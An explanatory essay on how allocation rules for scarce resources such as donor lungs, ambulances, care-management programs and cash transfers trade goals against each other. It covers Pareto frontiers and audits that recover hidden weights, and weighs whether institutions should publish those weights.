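# Making Value Tradeoffs Explicit When AI Allocates Scarce Resources

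## How an allocation rule trades one goal against another

A resource is scarce when more people need it than can have it, as with donor organs, subsidized homes and places in the best public schools. Most societies refuse to sell such things to the highest bidder, though *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) mentions Iran's kidney market as an exception. Some institution therefore has to decide who gets them by following another procedure, called an allocation rule. The rule may be a points score, a ranked list, a set of categories or a statistical model.

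Public agencies increasingly build these rules around software. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including tutoring for students at risk of dropping out, public housing and early access to vaccines. The paper describes any such problem by a measure of how good a result is, the information available about each person, and the program's capacity, meaning the share of the population it can serve. The software searches for the rule that does best on the measure, given the information and the capacity. But capacity is also a choice, and a planner may do more good by serving more people with a crude rule than by perfecting the rule of a program that is too small.

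A goal is what the institution wants from the allocation, stated in measurable terms, such as fewer deaths or equal access to care. Often nobody can measure the goal directly, so a proxy has to stand in for it. Liver transplant programs use the MELD score, which tracks the severity of liver disease, as a proxy for how badly off a patient is. No dataset records where people would need a helicopter ambulance, so *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues, 2023) tried two proxies in turn: where people live, and where past top-priority emergencies happened. The two correlated at 0.89 and led to different base locations in only two of eighteen scenarios.

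Many rules serve several goals at once. If a rule adds them into one score, the weight of a goal is the number that multiplies it. Suppose a score gives 2 points for each year of life a patient stands to gain and 1 point for each month on the waiting list. One extra year of life then offsets two months of waiting. This exchange rate is the amount of one goal that the rule gives up for one unit of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value tradeoff in nearly the same terms, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another. Doubling both weights would double every patient's total but leave the exchange rate, and therefore the ranking, unchanged.

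### Four plans for one ambulance budget

A hypothetical county has a fixed budget for ambulances and four plans for spending it. Analysts have estimated how many deaths each plan would prevent in a year.

| Plan | Deaths averted in town | Deaths averted in the countryside |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 10 |
| S | 3 | 3 |

Everything in the table is a factual claim, which the analysts may have got wrong and which better data on traffic or cardiac arrests could correct. Such data cannot settle which plan is better, because that is a question of value. LSE EUROPP Blog's *The art of following the science* (2021) similarly argues that science can show voters and politicians what a given tradeoff would mean in practice, and sometimes that an apparent tradeoff is illusory, but cannot determine the right value choice.

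Choosing between plans S and Q involves no real tradeoff. Q averts one more death in town and one more in the countryside for the same money, so nobody who cares only about those two numbers has a reason to pick S. S is dominated, which means that another feasible option does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

None of the other three dominates another. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) calls such options incomparable. In its example, a BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine because it is both cheaper and faster, but the BMW and an old VW Beetle are incomparable because the Beetle is far cheaper and far slower. The feasible options that nothing dominates make up the Pareto frontier, which in the county consists of P, Q and R. From any option on the frontier, the county can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another.

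Whether an option is on the frontier depends on what else is on the list. If Q could not be staffed, S would join the frontier, because neither P nor R beats it in both places. Adding a goal can also return an option to the frontier. A buyer who also wants a long car, for example, has to put the Lincoln back among the candidates. So an analyst who throws out a dominated plan is already relying on someone's decision about which goals count.

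Each move along the frontier trades averted deaths in town for averted deaths in the countryside. Moving from P to Q gives up six in town to gain four in the countryside, a rate of 1.5 to one. Moving from Q to R gives up four in town to gain six. P and R each avert ten deaths a year and Q averts eight, so a person who considers only the total will reject Q and have no way to choose between P and R. A person who thinks both halves of the county should get something will choose Q and accept two more deaths a year. *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region*, a study of ambulance planning, describes this as a conflict between utilitarianism, which here means serving the most emergencies in time, and egalitarianism, which means equal access for everyone. It finds no consensus on how to quantify fairness.

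Town and countryside are two groups receiving the same benefit, averted deaths. A welfare weight is a number for how much more an averted death counts in one place than in the other.

The same split between fact and value appears when the resource goes to individuals. Das, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, describes three principles that institutions use: helping whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off afterward, or whoever gains most. For example, treatment might move Ana from 1 to 3 on a ten-point health scale, Ben from 4 to 8 and Cleo from 8 to 9. Ana has the greatest need, Ben the greatest gain and Cleo the best final state, so doctors who agree on these numbers could still choose different patients if they follow different principles.

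### Priorities that nobody wrote down

Any ranking of people for a scarce resource decides who goes without, even if it came from a formula that no official ever discussed. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two common designs. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until too few places remain for a whole category. Everyone in that category then has an equal chance of getting one of the remaining places. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed percentage of the places.

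Say 100 people apply, of whom 20 have high need, 30 medium and 50 low, and the weighted design reserves 50, 30 and 20 percent of places for them. Each person's chance of a place is then:

| Design and number of places | High need | Medium need | Low need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 40 places | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Weighted shares, 40 places | 100% | 40% | 16% |
| Strict ranking, 20 places | 100% | 0% | 0% |
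| Weighted shares, 20 places | 50% | 20% | 8% |

The strict ranking contains no weights, but it makes an extreme tradeoff, because no number of medium-need applicants can outweigh one with high need. If the budget is halved, the whole loss falls on the medium-need group, which gets no places. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the relative gap between two social groups can grow without limit as places run out, even if nobody discriminates within a category, because the groups are spread unevenly across the categories. Lotteries and queues also imply priorities, since a lottery gives no weight to need and a queue favors people who knew to join early.

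A rule with a single reasonable goal can also leave rural areas further behind. In *Ahead of the ambulance*, Overbeek, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) worked out which volunteer first responders a charity in Lincolnshire, England, should train on a limited budget. They aimed to maximize the chance that at least one volunteer reaches an emergency before the ambulance does, and expected this to favor rural areas, where ambulances are slower. Spending one year's budget optimally raised that chance from 16.9 to 22.8 percent across the system, but most of the training went to volunteers in densely populated areas, and the gap between urban and rural areas grew.

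This happened because ambulances in Lincolnshire were slow everywhere and volunteers in town had many more emergencies within reach. Ambulances took almost an hour on average for the most common class of incident, so volunteers often beat them in town too. Each incident counted once, with no lower weight on rural lives, and most incidents happen where most people are.

In Iceland the effect of changing the objective shows up on the map. Gunnarsson and colleagues first used a standard model that maximizes the demand a helicopter can reach within a time limit. With two bases and a limit of 45 minutes, it put the second base at Sauðárkrókur and left the whole east of the country largely uncovered. They then ran a model that also counts how far away the people beyond the limit are, with weights of 1 on coverage and 1,000 on the distance term, and the base moved east to Grímsstaðir. (The 1,000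 does not mean that fairness mattered a thousand times as much. Coverage and distance come in different units, and a weight has no meaning apart from its units.)

### Why optimizing software needs a stated objective

Human institutions can often leave their priorities vague, but someone has to specify what optimizing software should maximize. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* (*Science*), therefore conclude that explainable machine learning will push policymakers to be more explicit about their objectives, and so about their values. Implicit tradeoffs will become visible, and the public may have to debate how to weight the competing goals.

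In *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, an essay for Brookings, the economist Coyle points out that a government can set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether the goal is to save jobs or to get the money back. Once it automates the decision, it has to pick one goal or give each a weight. Similarly, people who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Politics relies on compromises that leave the goal unsettled, but an objective function doesn't allow them.

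Her strongest example is the algorithm that graded British school students in 2020, after the pandemic canceled exams. It gave the most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years. This helped prevent grade inflation but penalized the best students at schools that usually did badly. Small classes were exempt because they had too little data, which let many affluent private schools avoid this adjustment. After days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used the teachers' predictions.

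The argument holds for the objective, but less surely for the tradeoff. In the grading case, developers had a precise objective, but the public saw the algorithm only after the damage was done. In Lincolnshire, the researchers published their full formula and were still surprised by the rural result. Even when an objective is written down, someone has to compute the alternatives to find out what will be lost by maximizing it. Officials can also now avoid specifying an objective at all by asking a language model, in ordinary words, to rank a list of applicants.

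### Weights in advance, or a choice from the frontier

Software can represent a tradeoff in two broad ways. One is to fix the weights before the software runs. The software then combines the goals into a single number, a step called scalarization, and returns the option with the highest total. If a death averted in town has a weight of 0.6 and one in the countryside 0.4, P scores 6, Q and R score 4, and S scores 3, so the county gets plan P. If the weights are swapped, it gets R, but no pair of weights would make this kind of sum choose Q. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this the known weights scenario and notes that it has no separate stage at which anyone selects among options. This is convenient when the same rule has to run thousands of times, or in the middle of the night.

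The other way is to have the software find the frontier and show it. The county's officials would see P, Q and R with their numbers, but not S, and would choose among them. Something close to this happened at the end of the Icelandic study, where Gunnarsson and colleagues did not choose between two practical sites for a base to pair with the existing one in Reykjavík. They had ruled out Grímsstaðir, a farm settlement with a harsh climate and no services nearby. Adding Akureyri would bring 94.2 percent of demand within an hour's reach. Adding Egilsstaðir would bring 88.5 percent within reach but would do more for the east, where advanced emergency care is hardest to get.

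Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue against guessing weights in advance in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their example is a reservoir that must generate power, irrigate farms and hold back floods. An engineer typically assigns a penalty to flooding and a reward to power, runs the software, and adjusts the numbers until the result seems acceptable. This process tests only a few of the possible weightings, and doubling the reward for power may not double the power generated. The engineer also has to guess the preferences of a government, which should be the one to decide between these goals.

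An explanation is easier to challenge when it shows the effect on each goal separately. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the risk of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. Someone who can see the figures for both the vase and the dog can object that the risk estimate is wrong, or that the estimate is right but the risk was worth taking. Someone who sees only a single score, in which swerving comes out 3.451 points worse, has no basis for either objection.

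Hayes and colleagues concede that the frontier can be too large to compute or to take in, and that a weighted sum is adequate where the weights are known, as with goods that have market prices. Even with a frontier, someone has to make a value judgment, because, as Emmerich and Deutz note, a final decision still has to follow. Officials who choose Q over P have accepted an exchange rate of one and a half averted deaths in town for each one in the countryside, even if they never say so.

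By comparing different weights, decision-makers can see how much of one goal they would give up for another before they commit. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) varied a single weight from one extreme to the other to trace the frontier between user engagement and quality for about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended. Average quality could rise substantially with almost no loss of engagement. A company that had fixed its weight beforehand could easily have missed this improvement.

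The choice between the two representations also shifts power among the people involved. Affected people, such as patients or rural residents, live with the result and often have no say in the weights. Officials set the goals and the budget and answer for them. Developers turn the goals into proxies and formulas, and choose the weights themselves when nobody provides them. Operators apply the rule day to day and can depart from it. Overbeek and colleagues report that when several volunteers are close enough, dispatchers in Lincolnshire already send the less trained ones to avoid wearing out the rest.

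## Finding the weights a system already applies

An outsider can often infer an agency's unwritten weights by comparing the people it served with those it passed over. Economists call this revealed preference, and they first used it to study shoppers. Someone who regularly pays a dollar more for fresher bread shows that freshness is worth at least a dollar to them. An auditor can study an allocation rule the same way, and researchers now run similar tests on language models.

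Besides a list of past decisions, an auditor usually needs a measure of the goal that is separate from the rule's own score, because almost any rule looks good when judged by that score.

### A proxy that leaves out part of the goal

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These services are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it actually predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

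Outside researchers can usually only run test cases through such a product. This team had the risk scores, the insurance claims used to produce them, the quantity the software predicted and the patients' later medical records. The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

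The researchers' test was to hold the score fixed and compare health. If R is the risk score and Y is how sick a patient turns out to be, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick on average. They were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

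When the researchers ran the same test on cost, the gap almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients later generated $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. The software therefore predicted cost well, and it did not use race as an input. But a Black patient with a given number of chronic illnesses generated on average $1,801 less in annual costs than a White patient with the same number. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work schedules, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. Because the software ranked patients by predicted cost, whatever reduced spending on Black patients also lowered their rank relative to equally sick White patients.

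An auditor can restate the finding as a weight. At the automatic cutoff, the rule treated 4.8 conditions in a Black patient like 3.8 in a White patient. This had roughly the same effect as an explicit instruction to count each of a Black patient's conditions as about 0.79 of a White patient's, which no hospital would publish.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically flagged from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers kept replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They used records of how sick people turned out to be, which a hospital doesn't have when it assigns places.

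A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The team trained three new versions of the software in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the patients each version placed in the top 3 percent:

| What the software predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
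|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The bottom row captures 4.4 percentage points less of the cost than the top row but 4.3 points more of the illness, and its share of Black patients is nearly twice as high. A hospital could defend using the top row if it mainly wants to find its most expensive patients, but not if it says it is looking for the sickest.

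Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they had little effect on the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random enrollment within each band of risk scores, at the hospital's actual rates, would have produced 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9 percent.

Illness is also a proxy, though a closer one. The program is meant to help people, and the sickest patients are not necessarily those a nurse can help most. Hospitals assume that need and benefit go together because each patient's benefit is much harder to estimate.

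The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build better health measures into a later version.

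Within a day of publication, on October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, asking it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The letter named a product called Impact Pro and described discriminatory results as unlawful "whether intentional or not," Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported. On that view, an auditor who finds a hidden weight does not also have to show that anyone intended it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that using past health spending can have the same discriminatory effect in the algorithms of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

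### A time horizon that caps the benefit

The period over which a rule counts benefits can also contain a hidden priority. In 2018, American lung transplant candidates aged 12 and over had a lung allocation score from 0 to 100. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, describe its two components: how much of the next year a patient can expect to live without a transplant, and how much of a year with one. The score gave survival without a transplant twice the weight of survival with one.

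Apart from the rescaling to 100, the score is the expected days with a transplant minus twice the expected days without one. Suppose Maya would live 50 days of the year without new lungs and 230 with them, while Noah would live 150 days without and 350 with. Noah gains more, 200 days to Maya's 180. But Maya scores 230 − 100 = 130 and Noah scores 350 − 300 = 50, so Maya goes first. One day less of expected life without a transplant counts as much as two more days after it. Someone who believes in rescuing those closest to death might well agree with that weighting, but they couldn't learn of it from the score of 130 alone.

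The one-year window is a separate choice. Under it, a patient who would live twenty years after a transplant can get no more credit for survival than one who would live exactly one year.

Britain's Transplant Benefit Score, which the National Health Service introduced for donor livers in 2018, was designed around a five-year window. It compares how much of the next five years a patient can expect to live with a new liver and without one. This can put younger patients at a disadvantage, as a made-up pair shows:

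| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 2 |
| Aged 60 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 3 |

The younger patient stands to gain more than three times as many years, but the older one ranks first. Both would outlive the scoring window with a new liver, so their ranking depends only on how soon each would die without one. A young patient who can survive longer without a transplant therefore ranks lower, and the decades it would add beyond the window are not counted.

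An auditor can find this kind of priority by recalculating the ranking with longer windows. In the example, the order reverses once the window passes 13 years. A short window may still be defensible, because long-range forecasts are less reliable and preventing imminent deaths is a reasonable goal in itself.

### Cutoffs and categories

The American rule sorted candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 categories by distance from the donor hospital, age group and blood type, and applied the lung score only within a category. It divided distance into six zones, with boundaries at 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 nautical miles. Anyone in a nearer zone ranked ahead of everyone in a farther one, however sick the people in the farther zone were.

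A rule like this has no weights to look up, so Stewart and colleagues estimated the weights that would most closely reproduce its rankings. They used 6,466 match runs from 2018. A match run is the ordered list of candidates that the computer produces when a donor's lungs become available. The lists averaged 402 names each, for a total of about 2.6 million entries.

Their method, a rank-ordered logit, gives each candidate a score V and treats the list as a series of choices. The model first picks someone from the whole list, then someone from those who remain, and so on to the bottom. At each step, candidate j's chance of being next is

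exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k),

where the sum runs over everyone still on the list. A candidate with a higher V is more likely to come next but not certain to. The software then searches for the coefficients that make the actual lists as probable as possible. For adult donors, it found:

V = 0.040 × lung score − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles − 1.601 (if the candidate is under 12) + 1.008 (if the blood type is identical to the donor's) or − 1.008 (if it is not).

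The first two coefficients give the exchange rate between medical priority and distance. Raising the lung score by 25 points adds 0.040 × 25 = 1 to V. Being 1 / 0.007, or about 143, nautical miles closer to the donor also adds 1, so each point of medical priority was worth just under 6 miles. Having an identical blood type rather than a compatible one added 2.016, equivalent to 288 miles or about 50 points of medical priority.

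Now take two adults with the same blood type as the donor. Candidate A has a lung score of 50 and is 200 miles away. Candidate B is much sicker, with a score of 90, and is 251 miles away, one mile beyond the first boundary. The fitted formula gives:

- A: (0.040 × 50) − (0.007 × 200) + 1.008 = 1.608
- B: (0.040 × 90) − (0.007 × 251) + 1.008 = 2.851

The model gives B about a 78 percent chance of ranking above A. Under the real rule, that chance was zero because A was in the first zone and B was in the second.

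As that contradiction shows, the main weakness of the 143-mile figure is that the rule never made a trade at that rate. Stewart and colleagues call their coefficient for distance a blend, because distance had no importance within a zone and infinite importance between zones. A candidate 240 miles away was at no disadvantage to one 10 miles away, although the formula would deduct the equivalent of 40 points of medical priority for the extra distance. Moving from 249 miles to 251 would lower a candidate's score by about a third of a point under the formula, but under the rule it crossed a zone boundary, and no number of points could make up for that. A fair audit would report both the average rate and the hard boundaries, because the average doesn't show how the boundary harms a patient at 251 miles.

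The formula reproduces most of the rule's behavior. In a sample of 2,359 match runs, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the formula's lists and the real ones was 0.80, so, leaving ties aside, about nine in ten pairs of candidates were in the same order in both lists. But in the worst run the correlation was only 0.27.

Stewart and colleagues also conclude that proximity was the most important factor in the old rule. They compare how much a candidate's score could change as each factor went from its best value to its worst. Distance could change the score by 30.9, and medical priority by only 3.8. This comparison depends heavily on the range of distances in the data, which went up to 4,415 miles. Among candidates within 500 miles of the donor, distance could change the score by at most 3.5, slightly less than medical priority could. The exchange rate is safer to quote because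 adding a distant hospital to the list doesn't change it.

Distance matters because lungs deteriorate outside the body, and long trips cost money and take up a surgical team's time. The coefficient of 0.007 therefore mixes a factual judgment about how travel affects lungs with a value judgment about how to weigh costs against the needs of sick patients far away, and data from a match run can't separate the two. The United States has since replaced the 36 categories with a points total, the composite allocation score, in which the weight on distance has to be explicit.

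### Benefit mistaken for favor

A rule may rank one group above another because its designers favored the higher-ranked group or because that group gains more from the resource. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor has to know how much each person benefits.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for finding such weights and tried it on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. Within poor villages, the program ranked households by a poverty score based on factors including income, housing, language and family structure. Indigenous households ranked higher than otherwise similar ones. On its own, the ranking looked as though the program valued an indigenous household about 1.8 times as much as a non-indigenous one (0.606 on the paper's logarithmic scale).

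Their model says that the value of paying household i is

ΔS_i = w_i × (a + b₁Δv_i1 + b₂Δv_i2 + b₃Δv_i3).

Each Δv is the payment's effect on one of three outcomes for that household: consumption per person, young children's sick days, or older children's missed school days. Each b is the value the policy places on an outcome, and a is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects. w is the household's welfare weight.

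The method works in two steps:

1. Estimate how much each kind of household gains. Mexico had randomly chosen 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait until 2000, so the economists could compare similar families with and without the money. On average the program raised consumption by about 16 percent and slightly reduced sick days, with almost no effect on school attendance. Indigenous households had larger gains in consumption than others.
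2. Find the values that best explain the ranking, given those gains. This step uses the same kind of logit as the lung study, applied to a single list of 7,767 households. Payments were almost identical across these families, so the economists could treat each household as costing the same.

A toy example shows how a ranking can reveal a welfare weight. Suppose a program ranks two hill families and two valley families, and an auditor knows how much each would gain:

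| Rank | Family | Gain from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hill | 20 |
| 2 | Valley | 15 |
| 3 | Hill | 18 |
| 4 | Valley | 14 |

Let a valley family's gain have weight 1 and a hill family's gain have weight w. The hill family in first place, with a gain of 20, beat a valley family with a gain of 15, so 20w must be more than 15, and w must be above 0.75. The valley family in second place, with a gain of 15, beat a hill family with a gain of 18, so 15 must be more than 18w, and w must be below 0.83. The hill family in third place, with a gain of 18, beat a valley family with a gain of 14, so 18w must be more than 14, and w must be above 0.78.

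The hill families rank higher on average, but the program gives a hill family's gain only about 80 percent of the weight it gives an equal gain in the valley. If the weights were equal, both hill families would be at the top. Real rankings contain pairs that contradict each other, so the economists use a statistical model that allows for errors.

In Mexico, too, the apparent favor toward indigenous households disappeared once Björkegren and colleagues accounted for how much households gained from the program. The welfare weight that best fits the ranking is about 16 percent lower for indigenous households than for otherwise similar ones (0.174 lower on the logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.225 lower to 0.042 lower). If the program had weighted everyone's welfare equally, it would have ranked indigenous households far higher, with a priority of 1.987 instead of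 0.606.

VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the economists' plain-language account, is more cautious about the negative sign. It concludes that the program showed no implicit favoritism toward indigenous households, with some evidence that it slightly disfavored them. This caution is warranted because the sign depends on the method. The main analysis measures gains by the logarithm of consumption, so an extra 100 pesos counts twice as much for a family that consumes half as much. When the economists counted every peso equally, the welfare weight on indigenous households turned positive. It was also positive when they used only who qualified, rather than the full ranking.

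In both versions, the favor toward indigenous families was still smaller, relative to the policy's other priorities, than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger benefits explain much of their priority, but it doesn't firmly establish that the program valued them less.

The audit also found that the ranking gave extra weight to poorer and larger households and to those whose head had less schooling. When Mexico revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households rose to slightly above the weight on other households, and the extra weight on poorer households shrank. Comparing two versions of a rule is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, since a flaw in the measure of benefit would affect both estimates.

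### Why a weight does not reveal a motive

An implied weight describes the rule and may not match what anyone intended. PROGRESA's designers built their score by classifying households as poor or not poor by income, then approximating that classification with more easily observed characteristics. They could have produced a lower weight for indigenous families without discussing one. They also ranked households before the experiment had measured who gained most. If they expected indigenous families to gain no more than others, they may have meant to favor them and still produced a ranking whose implied weights, given the true gains, did not. Stewart and colleagues warn that the value judgments they recovered from the lung rule may also differ from those its makers had in mind. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that policymakers who dislike the weights an audit finds can use the audit to correct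 the policy.

The results can also change a good deal depending on which outcomes the auditor includes. The PROGRESA model assumes that any effect outside its three outcomes was either zero or irrelevant to the policy. It leaves out long-term investment, for example, though other researchers have found that families invested some of the money. When the economists dropped consumption from the model, the estimates returned to nearly what the raw ranking showed, and indigenous households again appeared to be favored. An auditor who had measured only health and schooling would have reported that favoritism with no sign that an outcome was missing.

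An auditor who measures the right outcomes can still infer the wrong weights if the policy depends on something the auditor can't see. Suppose officials care only about how needy a family is, and judge this partly from how little it eats. Needy families may also spend more of a grant on food. An auditor who has data on food spending but not on neediness could wrongly conclude that the officials want to increase food consumption and value all families equally.

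The method has to assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the policy gives it. Without this assumption, an auditor could explain any ranking by favoritism alone. Björkegren and colleagues chose fine details of family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Officials seem unlikely to have had views about these details, but no statistical test in the study proves this.

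A weight near zero is also easy to misread. Health and schooling together account for less than 1 percent of the program's estimated value to the policymaker, although its official documents emphasize both. But parents decide how to spend the money, and for outcomes that parents influence, the model measures only how far the policymaker's values differ from theirs. A zero would mean that the policymaker agreed with the parents' balance between health and other spending, not that the government was indifferent to sick children. For sick days, the estimate is −0.05, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.56, which is too wide to tell from the ranking whether the policymaker valued children's health more or less than their parents did.

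An estimated weight can be misleading even when its confidence interval is narrow. The lung study had so much data that the standard error on its distance coefficient was below 0.001, yet the coefficient averages over a rule that never used distance in that way. A confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from a limited sample but not for the possibility that the auditor chose the wrong formula, so an audit should also report how the answer changes under other reasonable formulas, as the PROGRESA study does.

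Outsiders can do much of this work. VoxDev gives the example of a local charity that audits a proposed vaccine allocation and takes the results to a public hearing, without needing the policymakers' permission. The charity would need to know how the benefits differ between people, and a randomized pilot is the easiest way to find out. If the data cannot show whether some people rank higher because they would benefit more or because the policy favors them, the charity can still assume, for example, that preventing deaths is the only goal and calculate what welfare weights would justify the proposed ranking. Officials who reject those weights would then have to name another goal or change the ranking.

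## Whether to state the tradeoff openly

An institution that knows its own weights, because it chose them or an audit revealed them, still has to decide whether to publish them. It can publish the exact numbers or something looser, such as a range, or it can leave the priorities to a committee's judgment. The choice greatly affects how many people can see the priorities and object to them.

### What openness makes possible

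Offices that never compare their weights can avert fewer deaths than they could have. Suppose the hypothetical county's ambulance office rejects a change that would avert three more deaths a year in town and one fewer in the countryside. Its road-safety office accepts a change that averts one more death a year in town and two fewer in the countryside. Either decision is defensible alone, but if both offices had done the opposite, the county would have averted two more deaths in town and one more in the countryside. The ambulance office acted as if averting one death in the countryside was worth averting at least three in town, and the road-safety office as if it was worth averting at most half of one. Anyone comparing the two rates would notice the inconsistency.

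Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make such tradeoffs easier to see. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with a different objective and measure the gain or loss on each goal, which is impossible with a human official. This advantage disappears if the developer keeps the data and the objective secret.

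Openness also helps outsiders correct mistakes. For instance, after researchers audited the care-management software, its maker began working on better health measures. Applicants who know the weights can check their own scores and argue for changing any weight they think is wrong.

The case for consistency is stronger within one agency than across a whole society. Das uses Elster's idea of local justice, that institutions settle the ethics of each scarce good separately. Wartime medics treat the patients who will gain most. Transplant programs usually put the sickest first, even though operating on healthier patients earlier might save more life overall. They do so because passing over the sickest would make people feel that society could abandon them. Institutions also use queues, lotteries, quotas and rules such as women and children first, and many combine several principles. Most American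 homelessness services rank people by vulnerability, sometimes with a score and sometimes at a case officer's discretion, and shelters give priority to people fleeing domestic violence.

A single exchange rate would misdescribe a mixture like that, but an institution can still publish which principle comes first and when another takes over. Institutions have a reason to do so even if each one's rule is fair. As Das notes, a series of locally just decisions can add up to a serious problem for one group, and outsiders will struggle to detect this if every institution keeps its priorities private.

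### Reasons to leave the weights unstated

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue that some allocations force a society to violate values it wants to keep, such as the belief that life has no price. It can protect those values by obscuring who is sacrificed and why, for example by leaving the decision to a jury-like body that gives no reasons. Such choices may become more common because technology keeps creating new goods that not everyone can have, according to Kirkus Reviews' review of the book.

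But obscurity can protect prejudice. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis. According to Das, it relied heavily on ideas of social worth that favored people of higher economic status. Obscurity is also less likely to last now that outsiders can infer an institution's weights from its decisions.

A second objection is that the comparison itself is offensive. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to trade for ordinary goods. Someone who puts a price on a friendship has already failed as a friend, and an official who puts a price on a child's life may likewise seem unfit for office.

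In one of the experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In some versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or use the money for needs such as equipment and salaries. The researchers call this a taboo tradeoff because it sets a sacred value against money. In the others, he had one liver and two dying boys, which is a tragic tradeoff between two sacred values. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. They combined readers' ratings into an index of moral outrage from 1 to 7:

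| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was weighing a boy against money. Even when he saved Johnny, they were more outraged if he had thought for a long time about the cost first (3.43, against 1.51 if he had decided quickly). They were most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. A hospital that publishes a careful analysis of how much to spend on saving a child might get a similar reaction.

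The result is less discouraging for institutions that weigh patients against each other. Scoring patients for donor organs mostly involves tragic tradeoffs, and readers preferred visible deliberation for those. A health insurer with a fixed budget is in a harder position, but it can explain that the money it saves can pay for other patients' care. This experiment didn't test whether readers would have been calmer if the $1 million had been for treating other children.

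People may also be better at balancing moral values than their outrage suggests. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) proposes that natural selection favored a mental system for making compromises between conflicting duties, since neglecting one duty entirely was often harmful. If this is right, the public can make such tradeoffs but might still resent an official who puts a number on them.

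The philosopher Ruth Chang raises a different difficulty, that an exact weight can misstate the values behind it. Two options may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a committee can't decide whether a lung should go to Iris, who would gain eight years of life, or to Joel, who would gain five but is one step higher on the hospital's scale of urgency. If their claims were exactly equal, another six months for Iris would settle the matter. If the committee finds that it doesn't, no exact weight on urgency is right, because three years per step would make the original claims equal and any other number would make one of them better.

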